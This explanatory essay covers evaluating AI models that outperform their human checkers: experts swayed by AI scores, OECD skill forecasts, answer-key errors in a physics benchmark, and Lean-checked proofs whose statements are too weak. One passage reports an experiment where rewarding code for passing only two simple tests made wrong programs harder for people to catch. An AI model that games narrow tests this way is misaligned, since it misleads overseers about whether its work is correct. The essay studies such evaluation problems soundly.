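In the study by Dong and colleagues, the experts' agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) after they saw the AI's scores. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores where the researchers had not altered the AI's output. However, the experts would also have agreed more if they had all followed the same bad advice. The improvement in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller when measured against the average of the experts' own first scores.

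The narrator of one video said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is copied before division begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake. All 12 experts, who were experienced teachers, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Their approval of this item gave no information about whether the explanation was correct, yet a developer who relied on agreement would have counted the item among the most reliable.

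### Models beyond the survey's range

Evaluators' judgements can also become less informative because the model has become better at the task than they are. The OECD has tracked how AI compares with adults on the Survey of Adult Skills by asking experts which questions AI could answer. The OECD's *Setting the stage* reports that experts in a 2016 pilot judged that AI performed like adults at Level 2.

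The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes the next round, in 2021. Eleven computer scientists put AI at about Level 3 in literacy. They were asked to assume that a developer could spend up to a year and a million dollars adapting existing techniques to the test. A majority of the experts judged that AI could solve 93% of Level 2 literacy questions and about 70% of those at Level 3 and above. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 46% to 100%, partly because they disagreed about whether AI could read charts. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy. The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

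A brief search in late 2026 found no published results for a current model on the adult survey's own questions. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* ran GPT models directly, but on PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Leading models now correctly answer about 96% of a set of graduate-level science questions, which are much harder than the survey's, so there is little doubt that the forecast was right. By the OECD's figures, a Level 4 adult would solve 86% of the literacy questions and 90% of the numeracy questions in the version that the experts rated, so the survey can no longer show how far ahead of such an adult a model is.

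An evaluator can provide useful information about a model that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a model is right on 98% of two-option questions, and an evaluator who works independently is right on 90%. When they disagree, the model is still probably right, but the chance that it is wrong rises from 2% to 16%, which makes the question worth checking again. The evaluator's independence matters more here than whether they are more accurate than the model. Someone who reads the model's argument first and is persuaded by it adds no information, so a developer can preserve the evaluator's independence by collecting their answer before showing them the model's.

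### When the answer key is wrong

A very accurate model also exposes mistakes in the answers that developers use to check it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

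The model scored lower in the first marking, which counted several more answers as wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 items. If a model is wrong on 300, roughly one in ten of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. If a better model is wrong on only 20, the key is at fault in about 30 of 50 apparent mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also reported broken evaluations, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

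Chandra and colleagues could resolve the disputes because every answer consisted of numbers that were hard to guess. The specialists could redo their own calculations and see where they had gone wrong, without having to judge whether the model's reasoning looked convincing. Checking only the answers where the model disagrees with the answer key is a good use of scarce experts, but the resulting corrections can only raise the model's score, and any mistake that the model and the specialist share will go unnoticed. Such mistakes are possible because some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own problems.

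*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also points out that an analytical calculation can match the right value even though its reasoning is invalid. That hardly matters if a developer wants only the number, but if other researchers will build on the argument, someone or something has to check each step.

### Five experts and a computer-checked proof

Proof assistants can check the steps of a proof, as the recent history of Yang–Mills theory illustrates. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and for decades nobody could prove that its quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI produced a proof using AI and gave it to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians before publication. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that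 the written version ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI also supplied a version for the proof assistant Lean.

The committee concentrated on the Lean version. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and checking that it matched the written treatment. They had finished with this first submission by 25 November. They wrote that for such a problem, the computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

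Douglas and colleagues found two problems in OpenAI's submission that no proof assistant would have caught. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, and the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

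Some misstatements are discovered because they can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false. Lean accepts the statement but will never accept a proof of it. When a formal statement claims too much, the proof fails and someone investigates, but when it claims too little, as in the Yang–Mills case, the proof succeeds and only a reader who understands the subject will notice the error.

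That reading can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms used in the formal statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the rarest groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, but this is much less reassuring about whether the statement is too weak than about whether it is too strong.

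### What is left for people to decide

Checks that don't depend on human approval can replace direct judgement of many outputs, but somebody has to choose what they check.

| Check | What it can settle | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Whether the conclusion follows from the definitions | Whether the statement and definitions are the intended ones |
| Test programs | Whether the code works in the cases they cover | Which cases matter, and what should happen in them |
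| Recorded outcomes | What happened after someone used the output | Which outcomes count, how long to wait, and how much harm is acceptable |

The choice of what to check can matter as much as the check itself. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, rewarding programs for passing two simple tests made wrong programs harder for people to catch, while rewarding them for passing the full set of tests made the programs better. Both rewards came from running the code, so there was no evaluator to mislead. The difference was how much of the task the tests covered, and people had written the tests.

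Chandra and colleagues see a similar division in physics. A concrete calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory to study and a question to ask of it. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, current AI agents tend to propose problems full of details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and seldom switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two of their own carefully prepared questions did not fully specify the conventions to use, so they changed the marking to accept more than one answer.

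This changes whom a developer needs to recruit. Checking a thousand answers takes many competent evaluators, but writing a good test for those answers takes a few people with deep domain expertise. Because a mistake in the test affects all thousand verdicts, it makes sense to have a second expert review the test and to try it on outputs with known errors before anyone relies on it. Value judgements, such as whether a correct answer is too blunt, still need representative evaluators.

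Expert time then becomes the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to a Xena post, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. The authors have retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Anyone with the expertise could compare the formal statements with the papers, and the post gives no reason to expect failures, but as of mid-November nobody had done so systematically.
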